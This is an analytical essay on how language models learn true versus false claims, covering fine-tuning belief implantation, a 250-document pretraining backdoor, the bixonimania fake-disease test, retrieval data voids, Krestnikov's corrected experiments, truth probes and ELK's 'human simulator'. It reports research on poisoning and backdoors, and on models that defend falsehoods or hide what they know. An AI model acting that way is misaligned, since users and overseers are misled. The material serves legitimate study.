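The singleton argument assumes that the training text contains no errors. If every document on a topic gives the same false date, that date is the best prediction of the text, and no general rule would lead the model to expect a different one. A false claim that conflicts with a rule the model has already learned should take more repetition to learn, because the model has to store it as an exception.

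*Believe It or Not* (2025) gives some evidence for this difference. Researchers fine-tuned models on synthetic documents that presented a false claim as true. The models' answers typically matched the claim after 2,000 to 10,000 documents of about 500 tokens each. Less plausible claims needed more documents and more variety, since repeating a smaller set worked less well. These figures come from fine-tuning, where the new documents don't compete with trillions of tokens of other text, so they don't estimate how many documents pretraining would need.

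Far fewer documents can be enough to plant a behaviour during pretraining. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which Souly and colleagues used 250 documents to plant a backdoor, an unwanted response that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. A trigger that ordinary text doesn't use resembles a topic that no reliable document covers, because no other text teaches the model a different response. But a backdoor is not a false belief, and planting a false claim may take more or fewer than 250 documents. *Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026) studied false claims more directly by training models on misinformation collected from Facebook. The false relationship in those documents affected the models' responses on the topic even when the prompt contained no trigger.

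The best-known case of a topic with only false documents is bixonimania, an invented illness supposedly caused by looking at screens and rubbing one's eyes too much. A team led by Almira Osmanovic Thunström at the University of Gothenburg made it up in 2024, as Tangermann recounts in *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI*. The team uploaded two fake studies to a preprint server, a site for papers that have not been peer reviewed. ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot then presented the disease as real, according to the OECD's *AI Chatbots Spread False Medical Information After Experiment With Fabricated Disease* (2026). *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease* reports that three researchers in India also cited the fake studies in a journal article, which the journal later retracted.

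General medical knowledge didn't stop the chatbots from treating the invented disease as real. Nothing in medicine rules out a new condition with a strange name, though Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* calls the falsehood "painfully obvious". The chatbots may have found the studies through web search rather than learning about them in training, so the case doesn't show that two documents are enough to change what a model stores.

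Misinformation may also be more common where reliable information is scarce. In *How to Detect Information Voids Using Longitudinal Data from Social Media*, Scalco, Gesualdo and colleagues (2026) studied online information about COVID-19 vaccines in six European countries and found that misinformation was more prevalent in periods with little or no reliable information. This is a correlation on a subject that was in the news every day, and a scholarly topic that gets little attention may attract few falsehoods.

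### Looking facts up

Many current systems can search for documents and add them to the prompt before they answer, which is called retrieval. A model doesn't need to store a fact that it can look up. A birthday the model hasn't stored takes about 8.5 bits to encode, but almost none if a passage in the prompt gives the date and the model has learned to find and copy the right detail. That skill is a general rule that works for birthdays, opening dates and references, so the bits it takes to store are shared among far more questions than any one theory could cover.

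Retrieval reduces what a model stores only if the model can use it during training. A model trained without retrieval still uses capacity for every fact that reaches the threshold frequency, and adding a search tool afterwards changes its answers but not its weights.

Kandpal and colleagues gave GPT-Neo models a Wikipedia passage that contained the answer to each question. Accuracy rose sharply, especially on rare facts, and the usual pattern reversed, so that the models did better on questions with fewer relevant training documents. People also do better on such questions, perhaps because questions about obscure subjects tend to be simpler.

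In practice, a system also has to find the right passage. When the researchers gave the models the top three results from a standard keyword search, accuracy still improved at every level of coverage, and again most for rare facts. The search was slightly less likely to find the answer when the fact was rare.

Retrieval also makes learned rules more useful on topics that few documents cover. The models in *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models* could draw conclusions about unfamiliar names because the prompt supplied the arbitrary facts and the models already had the rules. Similarly, a model that finds the footbridge's length and material in a council report can use the physics it has learned to estimate how far the bridge will sag, without having stored anything about the bridge.

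But a search can only return what somebody has written. *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (2026) describes how misleading pages can outrank authoritative ones that don't address the terms of a question. A model that finds only one page about the footbridge, with the wrong opening date, has no rule for detecting the mistake. If the page instead gives an impossible length for the span, the model could in principle detect the error from physics alone.

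## When training text contradicts itself, does the correct answer win?

On subjects that people write about often, the training text usually contains the right answer and several wrong ones. If the compression argument holds, a network trained on this text should lean towards the right answer even when wrong answers are equally common. Krestnikov tested this by training networks from scratch on text that contains both a correct and a wrong solution to every problem. He has since corrected his first results, from March 2026, because his original test would have shown a preference for truth even in a network that had none.

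### Two solutions to every problem

The main corpus contains 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation. Each problem appears once with a correct step-by-step solution and once with a wrong one. Both solutions have the same format, so neither frequency nor style shows which is correct.

In one version of the corpus, each wrong solution has a random error in one step. In the other, all errors of a given type follow one false rule, such as a × b = a × (b − 1), which makes 10 × 5 equal 40. Some of the false rules for derivatives drop a term. A second corpus, the "standard" one, gives each problem only once, with either a correct or a wrong solution, so the contradictions are only between problems.

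Krestnikov trained networks with 3.5 million to 3.08 billion parameters, though most of the experiments used four sizes up to 86 million. He expected, based on the compression argument, that the networks would favour correct solutions over random errors but not over a single false rule.

### Why comparing two answers misleads

The original test gave a network the same problem twice, first with the correct solution and then with one wrong solution. Pair accuracy measured how often the correct solution had the shorter code length, and the chance level seemed to be 50%. When the wrong solutions contained random errors, pair accuracy was 65% for the smallest networks and 85% for those with 86 million parameters. It stayed near 50% when the wrong solutions followed a single false rule.

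Suppose, however, that a problem has one correct answer and four wrong ones. Half of the text gives the correct answer, and the other half is split evenly among the four errors. A predictor that copies these frequencies, with no bias towards truth, gives the correct answer a probability of 50% and each error 12.5%. The correct answer takes 1 bit to encode and each error takes 3. The predictor's pair accuracy is 100% because the correct answer is more probable than any error it is paired with, even though the errors have a combined probability of 50%. The two extra bits only specify which of the four errors occurred.

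The same arithmetic undermines the experiment that had looked most revealing. Krestnikov wrote several false rules for each type of problem and picked one at random for each wrong solution. Going from one false rule to two raised pair accuracy from 47% to 78%. He reasoned that with N false rules, a network needs log₂ N extra bits per problem to record which rule applies, which makes the false system harder to compress. But a predictor that only copies frequencies also gives the correct answer a lead of exactly log₂ N bits in this test, so the result can't distinguish between the two explanations.

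| False rules | Probability of the correct answer, copying frequencies | Probability of each false answer | Lead of the correct answer (bits) | Pair accuracy in the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 0 | 46.6% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% | 1 | 77.6% |
| 3 | 50% | 16.7% | 1.58 | 82.8% |
| 5 | 50% | 10% | 2.32 | 84.8% |
| 10 | 50% | 5% | 3.32 | 88.3% |

A model that reproduced the training frequencies exactly would score 100% with two or more rules. These networks had only 3.5 million parameters and estimated the probabilities imprecisely, so they got more comparisons right as the lead grew.

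### Counting the wrong answers together

The corrected measure lists every wrong answer that the error-generating program could have produced for a problem, and adds up their probabilities:

share = P(correct) / [P(correct) + P(wrong₁) + P(wrong₂) + …].

In the four-error example this is 0.5 / (0.5 + 4 × 0.125), or 50%. This is the null score, which a predictor would get by only copying frequencies from the text, and it stays the same however many forms the errors take. A higher score means the network gives the correct answer more probability than copying frequencies would.

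When the errors in the main corpus were random, networks with 86 million parameters gave the correct answer an average share of 59.0%. Their pair accuracy was 87.4%, so the old test put them 37 points above chance, but the real figure was 9. A 59% share makes the code for the correct answer about half a bit shorter than the code for "some wrong answer". Krestnikov found a preference for the correct answer at this size in both corpora, but none in smaller networks.

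The smaller networks' shares were far below 50%. Subtracting the gaps Krestnikov reports between the two measures from the original pair accuracies gives roughly 12%, 22% and 36% for networks with 3.5, 12 and 26 million parameters. A network that has learned what solutions look like, but can't distinguish correct ones from incorrect ones, would give all five answers in the example the same probability, for a share of 20%. With eight possible errors the share would be 11%, which is close to the smallest networks' score. A low share therefore doesn't mean that a small network favors wrong answers. Krestnikov lists this downward bias among the measure's limitations, along with its dependence on the network's architecture. The bias probably makes 59.0% an underestimate.

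He also varied the number of random errors per correct solution, with two runs of the 86-million-parameter network for each ratio. The null, which is the result expected from a model that only copies frequencies, changes with the ratio. If each problem appears once with a correct solution and four times with a wrong one, such a model gives the correct solution a 20% share.

| Wrong solutions per correct one | Null | Measured share | Share when right and wrong solutions are equally long | Pair accuracy |
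|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 56.3% | 57.3% | 88.7% |
| 2 | 33.3% | 44.9% | 40.9% | 79.4% |
| 4 | 20.0% | 36.1% | 31.4% | 76.3% |

(The first share is below 59.0% because this test uses a less strictly filtered set of problems.) Pair accuracy suggests that extra noise weakens the preference for correct solutions, but the share shows no weakening. With four errors per correct solution, the correct one gets 36% of the probability, which is 16 points more than its frequency. A network that samples answers from these probabilities would still usually be wrong.

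An ideal predictor of the main corpus would score exactly 50%, because half of the solutions are wrong. Minimising the loss perfectly therefore gives no preference for truth. The nine extra percentage points must come from the limits of a real network, which may have learned to predict correct solutions better than it learned the range of possible errors. This is a weaker form of the compression argument because it depends on which patterns a network learns most easily. A network that learned the errors equally well would lose the preference.

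### When the errors follow one rule

A single false rule produces only one wrong answer per problem, so pair accuracy is a fair test here and the original results stand. The networks had no basis for favouring the true rule, and across the four sizes up to 86 million parameters, the correct answer's share on the main corpus was between 43.5% and 48.8%. Part of the shortfall from 50% arises because the false rules give slightly shorter solutions. On problems where both solutions were equally long, the share was between 46.7% and 49.3%, and on the standard corpus it was between 49.3% and 49.9%.

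The one exception came from a separate experiment in which Krestnikov varied the complexity of the false system. In the simplest case, with a single false rule, the result was not at chance. Two single rules of similar length should compress about equally well, so description length can't be all that matters. How easily a network learns a particular rule may matter too, as it did for the cellular automata.

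When the false rule was more common than the true one, networks followed the majority, and being true gave the minority rule no visible advantage. This experiment used the standard corpus and the smallest networks. The networks gave the false answer the higher probability on 72% of problems when the false rule appeared in 60% of the solutions, on 85% when it appeared in 70%, and on 90% when it appeared in 80%. A network that copied frequencies perfectly would have favoured the false answer on every problem as soon as the false rule's share passed 50%, so the gradual rise reflects the networks' imprecision.

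Copying frequencies could also explain why random errors seemed to behave differently. Even when only 10% of solutions were correct, the correct answer won 59.9% of the pairwise comparisons. But if the other 90% is spread evenly over more than nine errors, each error appears less often than the correct answer, so a model that only copies frequencies would still prefer the correct answer.

A further experiment kept several possible errors but made it learnable from the problem which one would appear. In networks with between 418 million and 3.08 billion parameters, the correct answer's share then fell below 50%. The drop fits the compression argument, since errors that a network can predict should compete better with the truth. But the argument doesn't explain why the share should fall below 50%, and Krestnikov has not found the cause. The corpora with learnable and unlearnable errors also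 differed in other ways, and the networks with more than a billion parameters trained for less than half of one pass through their data. He therefore reports a shift in the share and offers compression only as an interpretation.

### The withdrawn claims

Krestnikov has withdrawn the claim that a network's preference for the truth grows with the description length of the false system, which had been the main evidence that compression caused this preference. He now presents the experiments on multiple rules and on description length as negative controls, tests that would have shown an effect whether or not the proposed mechanism existed.

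He has also stopped drawing conclusions from several other results. In one, networks trained on Wikipedia paragraphs, half of them with names and places replaced at random, favoured the original paragraph about 70% of the time. Pair accuracy is almost meaningless here because the replacements can take thousands of forms. The corrected measure failed too. Paragraphs with a single replaced name had 2,764 possible false versions on average, and even networks trained only on unaltered Wikipedia gave the true version between 1.7% and 5.6% of the total probability, when they should have given it nearly 100%. When the replacements followed a fixed scheme, with "France" always becoming "Japan", pair accuracy was between 46% and 49%. That comparison remains valid because each paragraph has only one false version.

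The old claims are still easy to find. A summary of Krestnikov's paper on OpenTrain reproduces the original abstract, in which accuracy rises from 65% to 85% with model size and adding a second false rule restores most of the preference for truth. An older copy of the paper adds that the effect persists in a network with about a billion parameters, trained mostly on educational web pages. That network favoured correct answers 77% of the time against random errors and 47% against a false rule. The current version calls its web-text experiment, which used 490 million parameters, descriptive only. The networks did produce these pair accuracies, but the results against random errors are weak evidence of whether a network prefers the truth.

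### Scattered errors lose the vote

The best defense of the compression argument is that if most of people's mistakes are scattered, a coherent false system will rarely match the truth in both length and frequency. The splitting among wrong answers that spoiled the pairwise test then becomes an advantage, because users usually care about the answer a model gives, which is often its most probable one.

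*Transcendence* (2024) describes this effect in models trained on the output of many experts. A setting called temperature controls how strongly a model favours its most probable outputs. At a temperature of 1, the model samples outputs in proportion to their probabilities. Lower temperatures raise each probability to a higher power before rescaling. In the four-error example, the model gives the correct answer 50% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 80% at 0.5, and this rate approaches 100% as the temperature approaches zero. The paper compares low-temperature sampling to a majority vote among the experts, and shows that it can let a model outperform all of them, which copying their distribution directly would not do.

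The model does not need a compact theory of the subject for this. If a question appears many times in the training text, a catalogue of answers and their frequencies would work just as well. Scattered errors are therefore a good reason to expect correct answers from language models, but one mostly separate from the compression argument. The model needs a theory when the question is new, because there are no earlier answers to count.

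The same effect probably explains much of another result in Krestnikov's experiments. When networks with 86 million parameters wrote out their own solutions, choosing the most probable continuation at each step, those trained with random errors were right 53% of the time and those trained with a false rule 36%. Smaller networks showed a similar difference, even though their shares did not indicate a preference. A predictor that copied frequencies would also do better with random errors, because they are spread over many wrong answers to a problem, while a false rule always gives the same one. Accuracy also varied widely between tasks. The networks trained with random errors got 79.5% of derivatives right but none of the multi-step arithmetic, which requires carrying digits exactly.

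Work on images shows most clearly how much label noise a network can overcome. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017), Rolnick, Veit and colleagues added 100 randomly labelled copies of handwritten digits for every correctly labelled one. Some random labels are right by chance, so out of 101 labels about 11 were correct and about 10 went to each of the nine other digits. Although nearly nine tenths of the labels were wrong, the best network classified 91% of new images correctly. It could do this because the correct label was still slightly more common than any other.

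Networks need a lot of data to detect such a small margin. With 10 random labels for every clean one, the networks needed about 2,000 clean labels to reach 90% accuracy, and with 50 they needed about 10,000. A topic with few documents may not provide enough correct answers for a model to learn the right one, even when the mistakes are scattered.

Rolnick and colleagues also concentrated more of the errors on particular wrong digits. Accuracy hardly changed until the most common wrong label was about as frequent as the right one, and then it fell. As with the false rules in the mathematical corpora, errors do little harm to a network's top answer until one particular error is about as common as the correct answer.

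In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025), the condition is that the experts' errors are uncorrelated. The paper also assumes that all the experts cover the same range of questions and that test questions come from that range. Arithmetic slips and typos are probably fairly uncorrelated, but popular misconceptions aren't, because people copy them from one another or reach them by the same faulty reasoning. For misconceptions, the most common answer wins, as it did when the false rule made up 60% of the solutions.

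### Do links between subjects expose a false theory?

The other part of the reply is that true theories connect many subjects more easily than false ones do. Kelly's example in *AIs Want to Be Honest* is that textbooks, maps and novels all confirm that London is the capital of England, and a model can then use that fact to judge other claims. In this account, facts form a coherent system, so a falsehood stands out because it doesn't fit.

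Krestnikov built a small version of such a link by adding a check to each problem. After multiplying two numbers, for example, the solution divides the result to recover the original number. A correct calculation always passes, but the false rule leaves a discrepancy that depends on the numbers, and a network that can't predict it needs extra bits to encode it. The smallest networks gave the correct version a shorter code in 70.9% of pairs, compared with 47.2% without a check. In an earlier version of the paper, the effect was strongest for arithmetic, at 96%, and much weaker for derivatives, at 53%.

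This is the closest these experiments come to the mechanism that defenders have in mind, and it did make the false system take more bits to predict. But the extra bits are needed to predict the check, which comes after the answer. That earlier version reported that the same networks favoured the correct answer only 43% of the time on problems without a check. They had apparently learned that wrong solutions end in awkward numbers without becoming any less likely to predict those solutions. Pair accuracy with the check also fell to 60.5% at 86 million parameters. Krestnikov does not interpret this drop, because he did not measure the share for these problems and pair accuracy can fall for other reasons.

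A false theory can also persist despite contrary evidence if its errors are regular. In another experiment from the earlier version, solutions included observations. The false rule predicted 40 items for 10 × 5, and the text then reported a count of 50. Networks trained on these texts still favoured the correct answer in only about 49% of pairs. The rule always falls short by the first of the two numbers, so a network can keep the false rule and learn the shortfall as a second short rule. Adding a different excuse for each failed prediction, which ought to take a lot of capacity to store, left pair accuracy at 48%. A network trained to predict the text only has to learn that failed predictions appear in it, even though a person would see them as reasons to doubt the theory.

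Real science offers far more checks than one per problem. An error in the theory of heat would cause discrepancies in engineering, chemistry and meteorology, and no single correction would account for them all. A model also has to store such a theory only once to answer questions in all those fields, which is what gave the theory its advantage in the break-even arithmetic. The mathematical corpora leave this out almost entirely, since the true and false rules apply to the same problems and answer equally many questions. One experiment did mix in correct problems from other areas of mathematics, but its results were too erratic to support either side. Pair accuracy on derivatives rose from 35% to 56% when those problems made up a quarter of the text, but dropped again when they made up half.

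The corpora also remove most of the cues a model could use to tell reliable text from unreliable text. In ordinary writing, true statements tend to appear alongside other true statements. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) uses this pattern to explain how a small network can come to represent truth internally. A corpus that pairs every correct solution with a wrong one in the same style offers no such cue. It therefore tests whether an answer's content alone is enough for a model to favour it, but it is a poor guide to how well a model would do when a medical textbook and an anonymous forum post disagree.

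The results also provide little evidence about arbitrary facts, because all the mathematical answers follow from rules. The Wikipedia experiment could have shown how networks handle contradictory names and places, but it had no usable measure for random replacements. The measure did work when the replacements followed a fixed scheme, and there the networks favoured neither the real geography nor the invented one.

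## When does a model learn who makes which errors?

In one of Krestnikov's experiments, the error could be predicted from the problem itself. In ordinary writing, it more often depends on the author, so a predictor that already has a true theory can compress the text further by learning which authors depart from that theory.

### What a speaker cue saves

Suppose half the texts on a subject come from careful authors, who get 2% of their statements wrong, and half from careless authors, who get 30% wrong. If the texts are equally long, 16% of all statements are wrong, so a predictor with the true theory but no information about the author needs h(0.16) = 0.634 bits per statement to encode whether the author got it right. With information about the kind of author, it needs h(0.02) = 0.141 bits for a careful one and h(0.30) = 0.881 for a careless one, or 0.511 on average. This information reduces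 the encoding by 0.123 bits per statement, or about 2.5 bits for a text of 20 statements.

The break-even formula applies to speaker cues as well as to theories. If describing how careless authors write takes 5,000 bits (an invented figure), the cue breaks even at about 2,030 texts. In the table, the overall error rate stays at 16% and only the division of errors changes.

| Error rates of the two groups | Bits per statement, author known | Saving per statement | Break-even point (texts) |
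|---|---|---|---|
| 16% and 16% | 0.634 | 0 | never |
| 10% and 22% | 0.615 | 0.020 | about 12,700 |
| 2% and 30% | 0.511 | 0.123 | about 2,030 |
| 0% and 32% | 0.452 | 0.182 | about 1,370 |

So the total number of errors matters less than how unevenly they are spread across authors. A cue of this size is not worth learning for one crank with ten blog posts, but it is for a movement with thousands of pages. In a network with limited capacity, the cue also has to reduce prediction error more than other patterns would in the same space.

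A cue can save more if it also predicts which error an author will make. Suppose the careless authors belong to four equally common schools, each with its own false rule, and the careful authors' few errors are spread evenly over the same four rules. Without a cue, identifying the rule behind an error takes 2 bits. A cue that identifies the school removes those 2 bits from the careless authors' errors, which make up 15% of all statements, saving another 0.30 bits per statement. Marty and colleagues' watermarks worked like this once the networks had enough images to learn them.

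Often no byline or style identifies the author, and the only evidence is what the author has already said. If the first statement in a text is wrong, the chance that its author is careless rises from 50% to 94%, and the chance that the next statement is wrong rises from 16% to 28%. If the first statement is right, the chance that the next is wrong falls only to 14%. On average, one earlier statement saves 0.014 bits on the next, about a ninth of what a byline would save. Even this small saving requires the predictor to recognise when the first statement is wrong, so it also needs the right answer.

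### A network that tracks whether its context is true

Ravfogel and colleagues built the simplest case of this. Each training sequence has four tokens: a subject, its attribute, a second subject and its attribute, as in "Churchill's nationality", "British", "the capital of France", "Paris". With probability ρ both attributes are correct. Otherwise the data generator draws both at random. True and false sequences have the same style, so the only sign that the second attribute will be random is a mistake in the first.

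The main experiment used ρ = 0.99 and 512 possible attributes. A network that ignores the first pair needs about 15.6 bits to encode a random second attribute, because it assigns almost all its probability to the correct one. A network that detects the error in the first pair spreads its probability evenly over all 512 attributes and needs 9 bits. Averaged over all sequences, the saving approaches h(ρ) as the number of possible attributes grows. h(ρ) is only 0.08 bits when 1% of sequences are false, and reaches its maximum of 1 bit when half are.

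Their network had a single layer, with one attention head to mix information from earlier tokens and a normalisation step to rescale the result to a fixed length. They worked out how a simplified version detects a false pair. The network retrieves the attribute it has stored for the subject. If the attribute in the text matches, the two signals largely cancel, and if not, both remain, so the internal vector is shorter after a true pair than after a false one. Rescaling then amplifies what is left after a true pair, including the prediction for the second attribute, so the network makes that prediction more confidently than it does after a false pair. They prove that without the normalisation step, no linear rule could separate true from false at the first attribute.

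The full network memorised the facts first, within about 1,000 batches. At that point it predicted the correct second attribute with near certainty even after a false first pair. It abruptly began to distinguish true from false contexts after around 7,500 batches, or about a million examples, and its confidence on false sequences dropped at about the same time. This order makes sense in terms of code length, because storing an attribute saves about 9 bits nearly every time it comes up, while tracking truth saves 0.08. The network also can't detect a wrong attribute before it has stored the right one. The distinction took longer to emerge when false sequences were rarer, but it still appeared when they were one in a thousand. It didn't appear when there were none.

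The evidence that falsehoods cluster in real text is weaker. Ravfogel and colleagues used 2,913 news articles in which annotators had labelled events as certain to have happened or certain not to have happened. About 2.1% of the events had the second label, and two events from the same article both had it about twice as often as chance would predict. But the labels are based on what the article reports, so an accurate sentence saying that a strike did not take place counts as "false". The figures are therefore at best indirect evidence about writers who make mistakes.

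Tests on pretrained models are more persuasive. In one, Llama 3 8B read sentences about which languages people speak. When two false sentences came first instead of two true ones, the probability of the correct answer fell by a factor of about 4.5. The model's internal activity differed on average between true and false sentences, and adding this difference at one layer tended to raise the probability of the correct answer, even after false sentences. The model was therefore using something like a truth signal when it followed the falsehoods.

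They also examined copies of Pythia 6.9B saved at different points in training. The last column of the table is the chance that a simple classifier, using the model's internal activity, ranks a true context above a false one. Guessing would give 50%.

| Training steps | Facts completed correctly | True context ranked above false |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 47% |
| 3,000 | 24% | 59% |
| 20,000 | 66% | 75% |
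| 80,000 | 82% | 80% |
| 143,000 | 88% | 83% |

Here the two abilities improved together for much of training, with no abrupt second stage. Normalisation did not seem to create the distinction in Pythia either, so larger models may learn it in another way.

In the small network, "true" means the attribute that training text most often gives for a subject. If most authors share a misconception, the same mechanism would classify the misconception as true and treat a correction as a sign of an unreliable author.

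### Truthfulness as a trait of groups

An earlier account put more weight on who is writing. In *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) proposed that reliable sources resemble one another in style and in what they assert, and that a model learns to represent them as a group. They called the group's shared character a truthful persona.

A group trait also takes fewer bits. Storing one bit of reliability for each of 1,000 authors on each of 50 topics takes 50,000 bits. If authors who are reliable on one topic tend to be reliable on the rest, one bit per author captures most of that information and also predicts what they will write on a fifty-first topic.

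Joshi and colleagues tested this with small networks trained on arithmetic. Each operator had a true meaning and a false one, so one author might read a symbol as addition and another as subtraction. Some authors appeared with only three of the four operators, and the researchers tested how the network completed their equations for the fourth. When the training data included a group of authors who were truthful on every operator, the network used the fourth operator's true meaning for truthful authors and its false meaning for untruthful ones. In the comparison data, each author who appeared with all four operators was truthful on a different pair of them. The network then tended to use the false meaning for the most truthful of the authors seen with only three operators, because the closest matching author in the data used it.

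They also trained probes, simple classifiers like the one used on Pythia. Just before the network answered, the probes could recover both the true and the false result far better than the result of an unrelated operation. This held whichever kind of author the text came from, so the network seems to have computed both results and then selected one.

Their evidence from a real language model, Alpaca, is more mixed. A probe given only the question could predict whether the answer would be truthful, but its F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, was about 65%. Fine-tuning on true answers to questions about common misconceptions raised the share of truthful answers to unrelated questions in the same collection from 39% to 74%. Fine-tuning on false answers cut it to 10%. On a second collection, fine-tuning on true answers raised the share only from 54% to 59%, well within the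 margin of error. Some of the gain on the first collection may come from the format, since many of its questions rest on a false assumption and "no" is often right.

The arithmetic doesn't address compression because Joshi and colleagues assumed that true and false answers were equally easy to compute. They acknowledged that true answers might be simpler in real text. They also gave each author a name token, which web text rarely includes.

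### Later tests

A speaker cue can affect what a model stores as well as what it predicts. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter model on statements that gave famous people made-up aliases. Each statement began with one of two random strings. Aliases introduced by the reliable string always matched the questions and answers elsewhere in the data, while those introduced by the other string never did. A second round of training used only new aliases, without any related questions and answers. The model still learned more from statements that began with the reliable string. The difference was small, but it grew with model size and with how well the string predicted reliability. However, in a more direct test, the model learned aliases better after a string it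 had never seen than after the reliable one, which doesn't fit the other results.

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested whether a model that plays an unreliable speaker still distinguishes true claims from false ones. They had models play historical figures such as Darwin, and used probes to score claims that people of the time believed but that are now known to be false. Fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B to play these characters raised the claims' scores by only 0.05, on a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1. The model spoke in character but still represented most of what it said as false. The role did have some effect, since the model represented these claims as less strongly false than falsehoods the character would have rejected.

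Sturgeon and colleagues also tested emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model behave badly in general. This fine-tuning had a deeper effect than the role-play training. It raised the scores of falsehoods about historical atrocities by 0.28, and when challenged, the model defended false claims 56% of the time, compared with 14% after role-play.

Results like these depend on what the probe measures. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, 2026) collected answers from three models playing 15 characters with false beliefs, including a flat-earther and a medieval physician. They kept only questions the models answered correctly as ordinary assistants. When they placed true and false answers after the same character prompt, several of eight earlier probes did worse than chance on Llama 3.3 70B. Many were tracking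 whether an answer followed instructions or was likely in context. A new probe, trained on examples that separate truth from both of these, ranked true answers above false ones 98% of the time, so the models had kept the distinction.

Models are less dependable when the cue is an explicit statement about a source. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026), two models shifted towards an answer even when the prompt said its source was right 0% of the time, which is a reason to avoid that answer. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) found large differences between models. When a source's stated reliability rose from 20% to 90%, Gemma went from following its wrong hints 1.3% of the time to 58.6%, while GPT-5.4 changed little. In *The SMeL Test* (2025), no model fully kept an untrustworthy source out of its summaries, even when told to ignore it.

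### Reporting beliefs or predicting people

The internal distinction lowers the loss because it helps the model predict both true and false text. Better knowledge of who believes what helps it produce both. In von Klinski and colleagues' study, a model wrote that the government had filmed the Moon landing on a secret set when its prompt described it as a staunch conspiracy theorist. With the ordinary assistant prompt, it said the landing was real.

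In *a naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* (2021), AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano asked whether training will select a model that reports its own picture of the world or one that predicts what a person would say. Suppose developers train a model to answer questions, using only questions that people can answer reliably. Both kinds of model would do well, because their answers agree wherever people are right. Their answers would differ on questions where people would be mistaken or deceived.

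The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* (2022) illustrates the difference with a diamond guarded by a camera. A thief takes the diamond and tampers with the camera so that the diamond still appears to be there. A person watching would say the diamond is safe, and a "human simulator" gives the same answer even if the system's own model of the room includes the theft. A "direct translator" reports that the diamond is gone.

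Christiano gives two reasons why training might favour the predictor of people over the honest model. First, the training answers will contain some predictable errors, which the predictor reproduces. Even if the honest model were 1,000 bits shorter, but needed 7 more bits to encode each error, the predictor would have the shorter total length, counting both model and answers, after 143 errors. Second, a model that already predicts human behaviour has most of what it needs to predict human answers, but to answer honestly it may need new machinery to put its internal concepts into language.

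Christiano says that many machine learning researchers expect the opposite. They think that honest reporting is natural to learn and that a sufficiently capable model will generalise that way. Joshi and colleagues' results give this view some support. If a network already computes the true answer and only has to select it, it needs little fine-tuning, and in their experiments fine-tuning on a fifth of the questions worked as well as fine-tuning on four fifths.

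Evan Hubinger, who worked on the problem with Christiano, questioned the second reason in *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*. A world model that includes people must already contain much about language, and an honest answerer could reuse it. The predictor of people might then be no shorter than the honest answerer. But Hubinger gives two cases where this fails. If the model represents people as networks of neurons, it has no account of language to reuse. If it represents how people reason, including their mistakes, the simplest way to reuse their language may also copy the mistakes.

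Christiano had proposed a way for the honest answerer to save enough bits to offset its own complexity. The network would contain both kinds of answerer, and training would fill in the network's description of people on the condition that the two agree. Correct use of language would then rule out most possible descriptions of people, which saves bits. Hubinger found several ways around this. In one variant, the two only have to agree on questions that the modelled person could understand, and a model of a person who understands nothing meets that condition trivially.

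For the first reason, Christiano suggested correcting the model only when one of its answers was unambiguously worse than another, instead of training it to imitate human answers. He was not sure this could be made to work.

The Alignment Research Center later received 197 proposals for getting a model to report what it knows, and awarded 32 prizes. One family of proposals would penalise a model for using too many internal variables to answer. The counterexample is that working out what a person will believe sometimes takes fewer variables than working out what is true. Several of the counterexamples assume that simulating a person is simpler than translating the model's knowledge directly into answers, so they describe ways training could fail without showing that it does.

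The probe results are only partial evidence here, because they come from questions whose answers people already know. On a topic where careful authors are wrong, a model that has learned to answer like them will repeat their mistake. Joshi and colleagues noted the same limit of their hypothesis, under which a model could not generalize truthfulness to contexts where it had never seen a true statement.

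## How do the conditions change as models and training sets grow?

The break-even points so far apply to a fixed amount of text and a fixed network size, but developers keep increasing both. New text can cover new questions or only repeat old claims. A larger network can store rare truths, but also rare falsehoods and more detail about who makes which mistakes.

### New questions or more copies

Suppose a topic has 300 different questions, each mentioned five times. With the earlier figures (a 10,000-bit theory, 7 bits per answer and exceptions on 10% of questions), 300 is far below the break-even point of 1,715 questions. The text on the topic then grows tenfold in one of two ways.

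| Text on the topic | Catalogue (bits) | Theory with exceptions (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 300 questions, 5 mentions each | 2,100 | 10,351 |
| 300 questions, 50 mentions each | 2,100 | 10,351 |
| 3,000 questions, 5 mentions each | 21,000 | 13,507 |

A larger training set gives true theories an advantage only to the extent that it is more varied. If people only copied the old claims, the catalogue is still a fifth of the theory's length, but the theory is now shorter than the catalogue if they wrote about new cases.

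Copies matter more for arbitrary facts, but a copy helps only with the facts it contains. Li asked models about little-known institutions and places. For subjects with pages in at least 16 language editions of Wikipedia, models got the name right 73% of the time and the founding year only 47%. For subjects with one to five pages, they got the name right 30% of the time and the year 26%. Models recalled the opening years of bridges about 22 percentage points less often than the bridges' prominence would predict, probably because most pages that mention a bridge omit its opening year.

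### More room for errors

Under the threshold formula of Gu and colleagues, a model with ten times the capacity can learn statements that are about 19 times rarer, or about 14 times rarer with the exponent they observed, whether the statements are true or false.

Suppose a network has a theory that correctly answers every question in a subject, and people usually get 1,000 of those questions wrong. Suppose also that the second most common error appears half as often as the first, the third a third as often, and so on. If the network has room for the 20 most common errors, it repeats those and gives the theory's answer to the other 980 questions. With ten times the capacity, it has room for about 380 errors (280 with the observed exponent), so it predicts the text better but gets about 360 more questions wrong.

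The larger network's extra capacity also lets it store arbitrary facts that the smaller one could not. Whether it gives more true answers overall depends on what people ask it and on whether the context leads it to predict what a well-informed author would write.

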